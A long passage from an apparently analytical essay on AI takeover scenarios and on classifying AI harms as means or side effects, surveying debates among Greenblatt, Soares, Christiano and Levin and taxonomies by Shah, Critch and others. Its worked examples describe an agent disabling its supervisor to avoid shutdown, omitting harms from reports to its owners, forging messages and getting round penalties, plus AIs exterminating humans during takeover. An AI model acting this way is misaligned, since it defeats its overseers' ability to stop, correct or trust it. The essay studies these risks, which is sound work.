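Greenblatt's 85% chance that the AI has a slight motive to keep people alive is the least certain number. The motive could come from preferences the AI picked up in training, or from others who would reward it for doing so, such as aliens it might meet later. One commenter on Redwood Research's post put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10–15%. Using that figure and keeping Greenblatt's 20% chance that the motive fails to save people, a slight motive would save them in only about 8–12% of takeovers.

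Another reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches and doesn't spend 1% of their money on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, and an AI that would rather have the galaxy than spare humanity will take it. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI sets aside a share of its resources however rich it becomes. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

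Both kinds of caring are coherent. In the kind Greenblatt has in mind, *k* stays fixed as the AI's prospects grow, while in the other kind the AI puts a fixed value on people, so *k* shrinks towards zero as that value is divided by an ever larger total. Nobody knows which kind training would produce, if it produced either. Later in the same discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%.

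### An AI that doesn't care at all

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had argued for a bleaker view in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He asked why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them instead of leaving them alone, and gave several answers in which the deaths play different roles.

Living things contain energy, so the AI could burn them for fuel. That would be opportunistic harm, at least if we describe it as destroying people's bodies. Soares recalled that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to the same area in a day, but said he hadn't checked the figure for years. The sun has far more energy, but an indifferent AI would take the energy on Earth as well, as long as collecting it used less energy than it yielded.

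If the AI surrounded the sun with collectors to capture its light, the Earth would freeze and people would die as a side effect. Soares's remaining reason is eliminative. People who have built one superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thought killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them forever while they tried to evade it.

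Soares argued that getting the AI to care about humans even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as getting it to share human values in full. His *Niceness is unnatural* argues that human kindness depends on many details. A very different mind would fill them in differently and probably end up with something people wouldn't recognise as niceness.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, replied to Soares's post that an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance nearer to 50% than 99%. He asked Soares to estimate how much an AI would gain by killing people. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend larger shares than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

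Christiano therefore thought that the question of whether an AI would care about people even slightly was the crux, and that Soares had hardly addressed it. He could imagine lowering his estimate that it would care to 50%, but not to 10%. He also gave his own list of the main reasons an AI might kill humanity:

1. Powerful AIs fight each other, and each has to develop quickly or take resources from people in order to win. Christiano thought this the most likely cause.
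2. Weak AIs make and carry out threats during a takeover, or can't be sure that people are harmless without killing them.
3. An AI has some other preference that is bad for people. It might want to turn the Earth into a data centre, be impatient to leave it, or simply dislike people.

He thought each of these was more likely than Soares's case, in which an AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them for their resources. In a war between AIs, most of the deaths would be side effects, because each AI needs speed and resources and would do just as well if people survived without those resources. A weak AI that kills people because it can't control them uses harm as a means. Harm is an end when an AI kills people because it dislikes them, but not when it kills them because it wants a data centre.

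Soares answered that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he didn't count as survival. He stressed that his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. Christiano's view of that case is close to his, and Greenblatt agrees with him that everyone would die. They disagree mainly about how likely indifference is and how many AIs there would be.

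The dispute hasn't been settled. A year later, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* (2024) called it "unresolved". When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Axios quoted him as expecting that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result.

### When the victims fight back

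If Greenblatt is right, an AI might kill billions of people through its industry while the rest survived. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), doubts that such an outcome could last. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who see that the AI's industry is about to destroy them will fight back.
2. This makes them an obstacle to the AI.
3. An AI that is strong enough to win will exterminate them to remove the obstacle.
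4. So deaths that began as a side effect lead to killing as a means, and few people survive.

An AI that boils the oceans has no use for the people who die of the heat. The guarantee test still classes their deaths as a side effect, and the argument doesn't show that they were a means. But the threat of such deaths gives people a reason to resist, and their resistance gives the AI a reason to kill them. If the AI foresees this, it might kill them before it starts building, and then the heat deaths they would have resisted never occur.

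People would surely resist if they knew what was coming and were able to. In Greenblatt's scenario, though, the AIs already hold effectively all power when the expansion begins. Levin thinks this would require people to lose power almost instantly, but they could also lose it slowly by coming to depend on AI systems without noticing how much control they had given up. Levin's first premise is most persuasive when the AI starts heavy industry while people still have armies and factories.

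Resistance matters to the AI only if it gets in the AI's way. The neighbours who blocked the plant's chimney gave the agent a reason to put up a fence because cleaning the chimney was a nuisance. Christiano guessed that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AIs could reduce its chance of being seriously inconvenienced by people to well under one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI would gain little by killing people that weak, but a small gain would be enough reason for an AI that was indifferent to them.

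The weakest step in the argument is the one from removing an obstacle to exterminating people. An AI could prevent anyone from building a rival by seizing all the advanced computer chips. One reader of Soares's post suggested that it could assign several superintelligent police to each person, which would take few resources compared with feeding that person. Soares thought killing would be easier than monitoring, and he may be right, but the difference might be small enough that even slight concern for people would lead an AI to choose monitoring.

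Sources also disagree about how hard it would be for an AI to exterminate people. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that killing a population is easy once you control it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to do it. But an AI with that much time and control also has less need to kill anyone quickly. Scientific American reports that a team at RAND, an American think tank, started from the opposite hypothesis, that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out. If so, deliberate extermination would be difficult, but being dispersed would protect people less against a side effect that changed the climate everywhere.

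Levin has another reason for expecting few intermediate outcomes. Billions would die as a side effect only if the AI cared enough about people to take power without killing them, but not enough to protect them from its industry. He thinks this range is very narrow. If concern for people held the AI back during the takeover, it should also protect them later, when *c* is much smaller. But an AI can leave people alive for other reasons. Greenblatt argues that in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AIs take over, killing people early would only have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AIs could win without it. Such an AI could take power peacefully and still kill people later as a side effect of its industry, for example by boiling the oceans.

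Levin puts a 29% chance on extinction or near-extinction, 8% on the AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% on fewer than 1% dying. He also says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. That figure would follow if every takeover led to one of the first two outcomes and the second killed half of all people on average ((0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 0.89). The calculation would leave out any takeover in which almost everyone lived, which is one of the possibilities in dispute.

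### Does cost explain more than the distinction?

In Greenblatt's account, an AI's slight concern for people protects them from dying as a side effect of its expansion, but not from being killed as a means to takeover. This is because he thinks *c* is tiny during expansion and may be large during a takeover. His rule, that the AI spares people when *k* is greater than *c*, is the same whether the harm is a means or a side effect, so his account doesn't show that AIs are generally easier to deter from side effects.

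An AI takeover could kill people as a side effect even if saving them would require the AI to give up a lot. Suppose two equally powerful AIs are racing to claim the same resources. If one pauses for a month to build shelters for people, the other might take a tenth of what the first would otherwise have won. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of its resources for people would not pause, and people would die. Their deaths would be a side effect, because the AI would expand just as fast if those people were already doomed.

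An AI with no rivals might want to stop people from building one. Killing everyone with a virus would take a trillionth of its resources, and the deaths would be a means to that goal. Seizing and guarding the chips would take three trillionths. Because sparing people would take only two trillionths more, the AI would seize the chips instead.

| Situation | Role of the deaths | Cost of sparing people (*c*) | Does an AI with a *k* of one millionth spare them? |
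|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding with no rivals | Side effect | A billionth | Yes |
| Racing an equal rival | Side effect | A tenth | No |
| Preventing a new rival, with chips it can seize | Means | Two trillionths | Yes |
| Fighting for power, with a 1% better chance if it kills | Means | A hundredth | No |

All the numbers except the billionth are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If we know *k* and *c*, learning whether the deaths are a means or a side effect doesn't help us predict whether the AI will spare people. Christiano's list supports this, since the cause he thought most likely is a side effect that the AI would have to give up a lot to avoid.

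Whether deaths are a means or a side effect helps to predict *c*, what the AI loses by avoiding them. If they are a side effect, *c* is what the AI loses by taking a precaution, such as pausing or providing shelter. If they are a means, *c* is the advantage of killing over the AI's next best option, which depends on how dangerous the victims are and what else the AI can do about them. A stronger AI has more alternatives to killing, which is why Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people while taking power.

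Whether the deaths are a means or a by-product also matters when *k* is zero. The plant agent ignored the neighbours' air filters but jammed the supervisor's window. Similarly, an indifferent AI that is expanding would ignore people who built their own shelters out of its way, but one that wanted them dead because they might build a rival would have reason to break into the shelters.

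## Whether the two belong in different classes

Anyone who keeps a register of AI harms has to decide whether to put the supervisor's fainting and the neighbours' illness under one heading or two. Most well-known schemes put them under one, because they sort harms by what people intended or what the AI knew, and neither depends on whether the harm helped the AI.

### Accident, misuse and structure

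*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes a division between misuse and accidents that was already standard in AI policy discussions. Misuse is people using AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. Accidents are harms that arise when AI systems behave "in unintended ways", such as a collision caused by a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings.

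"Unintended" here means unintended by the people who build or run the system. The plant's owners wanted earnings and did not intend for the supervisor to lose consciousness or the neighbours to fall ill, so both harms are accidents under the scheme. The agent cut the air on purpose, but the classification does not depend on the AI's own purposes.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division left out a great deal, because both headings draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

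Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, for situations in which the risk would stay about the same even if one person or system behaved differently. The smoke might be such a situation. If every plant in town burns the cheap fuel, and any plant that gives it up loses its orders to the others, the neighbours will be ill whatever our agent does. The fainting looks less structural, since the supervisor would stay awake if the agent left the ventilation alone. But this contrast comes from the details of the example. If owners everywhere were under pressure to avoid halts, replacing one agent would do little to protect supervisors in general.

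### What the AI knew

Dafoe also co-wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that keeps misuse and structural risks but replaces accidents with two areas, misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment is when an AI "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developers". A mistake is when the AI did not know that its outputs would lead to the harm. If the agent foresees the illness, both of the plant's harms are misalignment, assuming that its developers wanted neither. If the agent does not foresee the illness because the fuel supplier secretly mixed in a new chemical, the illness is a mistake.

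The definition of "knowingly" is broad. Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment if the AI caused it for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, so it must be present in the AI or its training. The AI doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words. It's enough if researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. In their example of harm from an extrinsic reason, an AI jokes about death to someone without knowing that the person is at a funeral.

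The case where the agent never opens the medical report on the fuel falls between these. The agent could have read the information but didn't have it, so under the literal definition the illness is probably a mistake. If the agent had learned the same information in training and failed to think of it, the illness would be misalignment. Many of the harms that earlier sections called overlooked would therefore count as harms the AI "knew" about.

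A mistake also has to come from a fairly short sequence of outputs, which separates it from structural risk. An unforeseeable illness that built up over ten years of smoke from one plant seems to fit neither area. Shah and colleagues allow for such gaps. They grouped harms that call for similar mitigations, and they say that their areas overlap and don't cover everything.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) was designed to put each risk in exactly one place. Its 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and labels each by who caused it, whether it was intentional and when it arose. "Intentional" means that the risk occurs as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A side effect can therefore be intentional, so the ordinary meanings of these words are misleading here. On this definition, the plant agent causes both harms intentionally, and the illness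 would be unintentional only if the agent didn't expect it.

### What the creators intended

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. If no unified group of creators is accountable, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, the type depends on what the group expected. The harm is "bigger than expected" if the group expected no major impact, "worse than expected" if it expected a major impact without much risk, and "willful indifference" if it expected a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. The last two types cover creators who meant the AI to harm somebody, with one type for criminals and one for states.

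One plant is too small for this scheme, so suppose the same agent runs thousands. The supervisors' fainting falls under "worse than expected", where Critch and Russell discuss an AI with an incentive to stop its user from turning it off. The smoke belongs there too if the creators thought the fuel was safe. If they knew about the smoke and accepted it for profit, it is willful indifference, which Critch and Russell describe as harm that creators allow "as a side effect of a primary goal".

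This is the distinction from double effect, but it applies to the company and not to the AI. A company can merely tolerate a harm that its AI uses as a means, as in the story that illustrates willful indifference. An invented firm, X-corp, uses an automated system to try out changes to its product. The system learns to attract users by getting existing users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the company carries on because the strategy is profitable. By the guarantee test, the users' problems are a means of gaining users, because the system would not need to cause them if people were going to have them anyway.

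*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also sorts harm by people's intentions, which has the same effect on a smaller scale. It divides the harm that agents do by whether the operator was benign or malicious, and counts all harm under a benign operator as unintentional, including harm from an agent's "harmful intermediate objectives". One example is an agent instructed to reduce the number of customers who leave. If it threatened anyone who tried to cancel, the threats would be its means of doing the job, but they would fall into the same class as harm from a misread instruction.

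### Protesters killed as pests

The scheme closest to the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect comes from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), which classifies events in which AI leads to the deaths of all or almost all people. It first separates events that had an intent to kill behind them from those that did not, then divides the intentional ones by whether the intent was a state's, an institution's, an individual's or an AI's.

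If both harms in the plant case were fatal, under the guarantee test the agent would have killed the supervisor intentionally and the neighbours unintentionally. Of the four main schemes, only this one separates the two harms by what the agent was aiming at.

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate unintentional extinction with a story in which, they say, nobody involved has a goal of killing humans. Robots take over most work and then most political power. Covering farmland with solar panels is more profitable than growing food on it, so people begin to go hungry. Pollution that is toxic to humans doesn't affect the machines. Some people protest violently to regain control, and the machines kill them "as pests", while most of the rest starve.

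Killing people as pests is eliminative harm, so the story does contain an intent to kill. In a footnote that adds to the difficulty, Critch and Tsimerman count an extinction as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people, as long as the other deaths followed from those killings. They compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which, as they explain it, if a single murder leads to mass killing as collateral damage, all of the killing counts as murder.

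One defense of their classification is that the famine began before the protests and would have continued without them. That is right if the protesters had no chance of winning. But if they might have won and restored farming, killing them is part of the reason everyone else starved, and by the footnote the whole extinction is intentional. The class then depends on whether a failed uprising could have succeeded, although most of the victims starved either way.

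The scheme's tie-breaking rule is to put an event in the first category it fits, and the unintentional category comes first. The rule doesn't help, because an event fits that category only if there was no intent to kill.

The story about intentional killing by an AI is mixed too. After the AI's side wins a war, the AIs harvest the surviving people as building material and fuel. As with the agent that wanted people's carbon, the deaths are strictly a side effect of taking people apart, so this stage alone might not count as intentional killing. The story still fits its class because there is intent to kill in the war.

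This is how the plant's harms come out under each scheme:

| What the scheme sorts by | Supervisor faints | Neighbours fall ill, and the agent foresaw it | Neighbours fall ill from an unknown chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people misused the AI | Accident | Accident, or structural if all plants do it | Accident, or structural if all plants do it |
| What the AI knew | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mistake |
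| What the creators expected and intended | Worse than expected | Worse than expected, or willful indifference if the creators knew | Worse than expected |
| Intent to kill, if the harm is fatal | Intentional | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Whether the outcome was expected | Intentional | Intentional | Unintentional |

A taxonomy can cover every harm and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether they occurred on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. At least four ways of classifying the plant's harms might meet this standard.

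### A separate class for means

One could classify the side effects as accidents and put harm as a means in a separate class. The main argument for this is that an agent that needs a harm tends to cause it again after someone has undone it, so readers of the register should be able to see which harms may return.

A second argument for separate classes is that a single class can hide a trend. Suppose a laboratory records 95 accidental deletions and 5 sabotaged shutdowns in one month, and 60 deletions and 20 sabotaged shutdowns in the next. If it logs them all as accidents, the total falls from 100 to 80 and the laboratory seems to be getting safer, although sabotage has quadrupled.

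Shah and colleagues partly separate harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Within misalignment, they say they are most concerned about deceptive alignment, a case of harm as a means in which an AI knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people don't want and "deliberately disempowers humans to achieve that goal".

Krueger (2023), however, objected in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "accident" made the risk of extinction sound unpredictable and absolved people who should have known better. He wrote "A known side-effect is not an accident" in the discussion below the post.

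Several readers disagreed with him that "accident" implies nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted some way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so as they wished. Newcomers assume he means the second, however often he tells them otherwise. Olivier Coutu replied that people who work on road safety are abandoning "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault.

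The dispute was about what developers know, but Krueger's sentence applies equally to the plant agent, which predicts the neighbours' illness every day. If "accident" is useful in a register of AI harms, it is for harms the agent overlooked or couldn't have foreseen. "Side effect" can cover both these and foreseen harms without implying that anyone was surprised.

### Thomson and Scanlon

Any scheme that sorts harms by what the agent was aiming at faces a moral objection, because the division looks like a ranking. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a person's intention doesn't settle whether an act is permissible. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory that has houses next to it. We would want to know about the war, the factory and the number of people at home. It would be odd to tell him that the answer depends on his intention in dropping the bombs,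 as if he could find out whether the raid was allowed by examining his own mind. Scanlon similarly argued that a bad intention shows that something was wrong with how a person decided, but that whether they may act depends on the reasons for and against the act.

If this is right, being a side effect does not make the neighbours' illness a lesser wrong. Listing it in a register under a milder-sounding heading than the fainting would mislead readers.

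One can reply that the class is meant to help predict what the agent will do and implies nothing about blame. Doctors sort outbreaks by whether the infection spreads through water or air because that tells them where to look for the next case, without judging either route morally worse. Thomson and Scanlon can both accept such a classification. Scanlon allowed that a person's intention can matter as evidence of what they will do.

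I find this reply convincing for an engineer's incident log, but less so for a public register, because readers will bring their own associations to a word like "intentional" however the introduction defines it. People who disapprove of an outcome are also quicker to see intent behind it. A public register could reduce both problems by recording the severity of each harm separately from its role in the agent's plan.

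### One class for one cause

A different view is that both harms belong in one class because the same faulty goal produced them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes this approach, sorting risks by causal responsibility to find where to intervene. It classes harm as misalignment when an AI system generates the harm itself despite good human intentions. This can happen through specification gaming, where developers reward the wrong thing, or goal misgeneralisation, where the AI learns a goal that fitted its training but goes wrong in new situations. On this view, the plant's owners made one error when they set earnings as the agent's only goal.

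The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose we repair the goal so that it subtracts *w* for each person the agent hurts, whether the person faints or falls ill. Cutting the air gains 15 and hurts one person, so the agent stops doing it when *w* is above 15. It stops burning the cheap fuel, as before, when *w* is above 2.5.

| Value of *w* | Cuts the air? | Burns the cheap fuel? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
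| 5 | Yes | No |
| 20 | No | No |

A large enough correction prevents both harms, as we'd expect if they had a common cause. But with *w* at 5, the neighbours recover and the supervisor still faints. Someone who watched only the total number of victims would see it fall from five to one and might conclude that the correction had nearly worked. Which harm disappears first depends on the numbers. If the cheap fuel saved 100 a day, the agent would keep burning it until *w* passed 25, and the supervisor would be safe before the neighbours.

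A bigger difficulty is that the supposed shared cause, a misaligned goal, may be absent. The robot vacuum that spread animal droppings may have had a good goal. Harm as a means doesn't require a strange goal either. As far as Anthropic could tell, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package only to complete its assigned task. People who file a new incident under "misaligned goal" are drawing a conclusion about its cause, usually before anyone has investigated.

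### A line at knowledge

The third approach separates harms the agent foresaw from harms it didn't, regardless of what it was aiming at. Shah and colleagues and Slattery and colleagues both draw versions of this line, as do some people who grade experiments. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that judges a test like the one in which Alex could cancel a trapped executive's rescue. The judge has to decide whether the AI "INTENTIONALLY chose to let someone die". The AI's behaviour counts as harmful if it understood that an override code would prevent the rescue and used the code anyway in pursuit of other goals. If the AI thought the code would send help, the death counts as a tragic misunderstanding. Under these instructions, cancelling the rescue to keep a radio channel free would count as harmful, even though the death did nothing to clear the channel.

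Criminal law distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect, but the difference seldom decides a murder case. The American Model Penal Code ranks knowledge just below purpose, yet a killing in either state of mind is murder. England's Law Commission proposed in 1993 that a person aiming at one result also intends another if "he knows that it would occur in the ordinary course of events" were he to succeed. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* adds an exception for results the person was acting to avoid, which protects a surgeon whose patient was likely to die. Ashton also suggests that algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as side effects than by aiming at them, and concludes that a narrow definition of intent would let unacceptable outcomes pass as "unintended side-effects".

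Drawing the line at knowledge also largely avoids the closeness problem. The supervisor's memory damage was part of the means in one diagram of the plant and a side effect in another, but the agent foresaw it in both. The cave explorers may argue about whether they intended the fat man's death, but they can't claim they didn't expect it.

A foreseen side effect can also lead to harm as a means. Suppose the owners would ban the cheap fuel if they heard that it made anyone ill, and the agent writes them a daily report. The fuel is worth 10 a day and the agent loses nothing by leaving the illness out of the report, so it leaves it out. The illness is still a side effect, but misleading the owners is a means of keeping the fuel. An agent can have this reason to deceive only about harms it knows of. In their summary of the risk areas, Shah and colleagues describe misalignment as the case where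 "The AI is an adversary". That description fits the fainting from the start, and it fits the smoke once somebody has the power to stop it and the agent expects them to use that power.

The line can't separate an agent that would jam the supervisor's window from one that would let the neighbours install their filters, because both knew about the harm.

It is also hard to establish what a model knew. During Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, although separate copies of the model judged most of the same evidence to be real. By Shah and colleagues' broad definition, the harm is probably misalignment, because the model could have predicted that it would affect real systems. If we go by what the model wrote at the time, it didn't expect to affect anyone real, so the harm is unintentional in Slattery and colleagues' sense. Two groups that both base the distinction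 roughly on knowledge could therefore classify the same incident differently.

### Labelling harms instead of events

All three approaches have trouble with events that contain several harms. The malicious package was meant to run on the fictional target's machine, but it also ran on fifteen machines that the plan didn't need. In the extinction story, the machines killed the protesters as a means, and the famine was a side effect. If we label each harm separately, we can classify the story without first working out whether the uprising could have succeeded.

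One practical reason people prefer a single label for each event is that it lets them add up the risks of different categories. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample safety case for an invented company's coding agent. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one divides possible harms by whether they involve human malice and gives each branch a maximum probability, which is 1 in 20,000 for malice. These maximums can be added together only if every scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so scenarios with more than one cause go to the branch of the dominant cause. The sample lists the objection that nobody has yet tested this rule on hybrid cases.

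Adding the counts for the two labels can overstate the number of incidents, because some incidents contain both kinds of harm. Suppose a register has 100 incidents, of which 30 contain only harm as a means, 50 contain only side effects and 20 contain both. Counting by label gives 50 incidents with harm as a means and 70 with side effects, a total of 120. Assigning the 20 mixed incidents to a dominant cause brings the total back to 100, but it leaves out one of the two kinds of harm in each of them. It's better to count each incident once in the total and report the overlap beside the counts for the two labels.

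Entries for the plant might look like this, if the owners knew about the smoke but not that it was making people ill:

| Harm | Role in the agent's plan | Did the agent foresee it? | Did the owners want or accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor faints | Means | Yes | No |
| Supervisor's memory suffers lasting damage | Side effect | Yes | No |
| Neighbours fall ill | Side effect | Yes | No |
| Daily report misleads the owners | Means | Yes | No |

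A reader can work out most of the other schemes' classes from a register like this one. The third column separates misalignment from mistakes, and the fourth separates willful indifference from harm that turned out worse than the creators expected. But a reader can't tell from the label "misalignment" or "accident" which harms the agent needed to reach its goal. Structural risks would need another column for whether the harm would have happened even if this agent had behaved differently.

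The second column is the hardest to fill in because it requires knowing what the agent would have done if the harm was going to happen anyway. Investigators can more often establish what an agent had read and what its owners had approved. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer may have been coercion or revenge, so the correct entry for now is "unknown".

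## Whether the two need different remedies

The plant's owners now have a register of harms, and they want to keep the supervisor awake and the neighbours healthy. They can reduce what the agent gains from causing a harm, make the harm physically harder to cause, forbid it with a rule, or take some decisions away from the agent. We can try each remedy on both harms.

### How large a penalty has to be

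Suppose the owners take 12 off the agent's score on any day when the neighbours fall ill. Cheap fuel is then worth 90 − 12 = 78, while clean fuel is still worth 80, so the agent burns clean fuel. Next they take 12 off on any day when the supervisor faints. Cutting the air is now worth 95 − 12 = 83, which is still more than 80, so the agent keeps cutting it. A penalty of 16 lowers that to 79, so the agent stops.

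Harm as a means doesn't necessarily need a heavier penalty than harm as a side effect. As with the amount *w* in the repaired goal, a penalty only has to exceed what the agent gains over its best harmless alternative. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that has information about its user's taste and can show either content the user likes or addictive content. Addicting the user is a means of getting them to watch, but they would watch the content they like too. The system gains nothing extra from the harm, so the smallest penalty would be enough to stop it.

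The gain from disabling an overseer is harder to keep track of, though. It is the chance of a halt times the loss from a halt, minus the cost of disabling the overseer. If the plant grew until a day's running earned 1,000, cutting the air would gain 0.2 × 1,000 − 5 = 195, and a penalty of 16 would be too small to deter it. If a stricter supervisor halted the plant on half of all days, the gain at the old earnings would be 45. The owners would therefore have to raise the penalty whenever supervision improved. The saving on fuel could also grow, but closer supervision would not be the cause.

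Either penalty works only if the owners find out about the harm. A penalty on the smoke therefore gives the agent a reason to leave the illness out of its daily report, just as the threat of a ban did.

### Filters and locks

A penalty gives an agent reason to look for a way to keep the gain without the harm. With a penalty of 12 on the smoke, the agent would itself fit a filter that used 1 a day of power, because filtered cheap fuel is worth 89. With a penalty of 16 on fainting, it might forge a message that sends the supervisor to another site for the day, which would leave the supervisor unhurt but nobody able to stop the plant. If the forgery reduced the gain by 3, the plan would be worth 97, with no penalty.

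In both cases the agent has found a way around the penalised harm. It wanted only a lower bill in the fuel case, but in the supervisor case it wanted a plant that nobody could halt, which is dangerous even if no one gets hurt in the process.

An AI agent can cause harm as a means to a harmless end. The coding agent that emptied a user's source file was trying to avoid copying the same text twice. A penalty for emptying files would push it towards checking whether the text was already there. Penalising the harm works well in that case because the agent's purpose was harmless.

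The owners could also make the harm physically impossible, for example by welding the vents open so that the agent can't cut the air. But removing the risk of a halt would still be worth 20 a day to the agent, so it would gain from any other method that costs less than 20, such as putting a sleeping pill in the supervisor's coffee for 7 or fitting a new lock on the control room door for 12. The owners would have to anticipate every such method.

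If the owners fit a filter to the chimney, the agent has no reason to look for another way to make the neighbours ill, but it may have a reason to remove the filter. If the filter reduces the plant's earnings by 1 a day, the agent would spend up to 1 a day to switch it off. If the filter costs the plant nothing, the agent has no reason to touch it. The owners can therefore protect the neighbours by making the filter cheap to run, but making the vents cheap to weld would not protect the supervisor.

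### Penalising changes that nobody listed

Nobody can list every harm in advance, which was the difficulty that Amodei and colleagues raised about their cleaning robot. One response is to penalise an agent for disrupting the world more than its task requires, whatever form the disruption takes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this score at each step:

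*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state that the world is now in, *s′* is a baseline state to compare it with, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. They call their measure of disruption, *d*, relative reachability:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ<sub>*x*</sub> max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers every possible state *x*, and |*S*| is the number of states. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can be sure of getting there and 0 if it can't get there at all, so *d* is the share of states that the agent has put out of reach. Earlier penalties depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so once an agent had broken one vase, they gave it no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

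At the plant, suppose that the smoke makes the neighbours permanently ill and that the fainting permanently damages the supervisor's memory. If we ignore everything else, the world has four states, since each harm either has happened or hasn't. Either harm alone puts two states out of reach, and both together put three out of reach. These are the agent's scores for a single day:

| What the agent does | Earnings | States out of reach | Score if *β* = 24 | Score if *β* = 32 | Score if *β* = 40 |
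|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Burns the cheap fuel | 90 | 2 of 4 | 78 | 74 | 70 |
| Cuts the air | 95 | 2 of 4 | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| Both | 105 | 3 of 4 | 87 | 81 | 75 |

The measure treats the two harms alike because it ignores their role in the agent's plan. With *β* at 32, each harm alone carries a penalty of 16, which is enough to deter the agent. But the penalties fail to deter it when it can do both. After it has damaged the supervisor's memory, making the neighbours ill puts only one more state out of reach, so the second harm adds a penalty of only 8.

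If the supervisor faints and fully recovers, every state is still reachable, so under this version the agent could cut the air every day without penalty. A discounted version, in which *R* falls as the number of steps needed to reach a state rises, would put some penalty on temporary harm.

### Penalties that give a reason to interfere

The choice of baseline matters a lot. The obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. The agent has to reach a certain square, and touching the dish doesn't change how quickly it can get there. If the diner eats the sushi, nobody can bring it back, so some states become unreachable. Agents with a relative reachability penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt, while an agent with no penalty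 usually left it alone.

The agent kept the food from the diner as a means of avoiding the penalty. If the diner had already gone home, the dish would have been safe and the agent would have had no reason to move it. So a remedy for side effects led the agent to use harm as a means, which it previously had no reason to do.

The same could happen at the plant. Suppose the supervisor is about to order the demolition of a disused boiler house, and the agent is penalized 12 for its loss relative to the starting state. Cutting the air lowers the agent's score by 5 but makes the supervisor faint before giving the order. The agent would therefore gain 7 by cutting the air even if there were no stop button.

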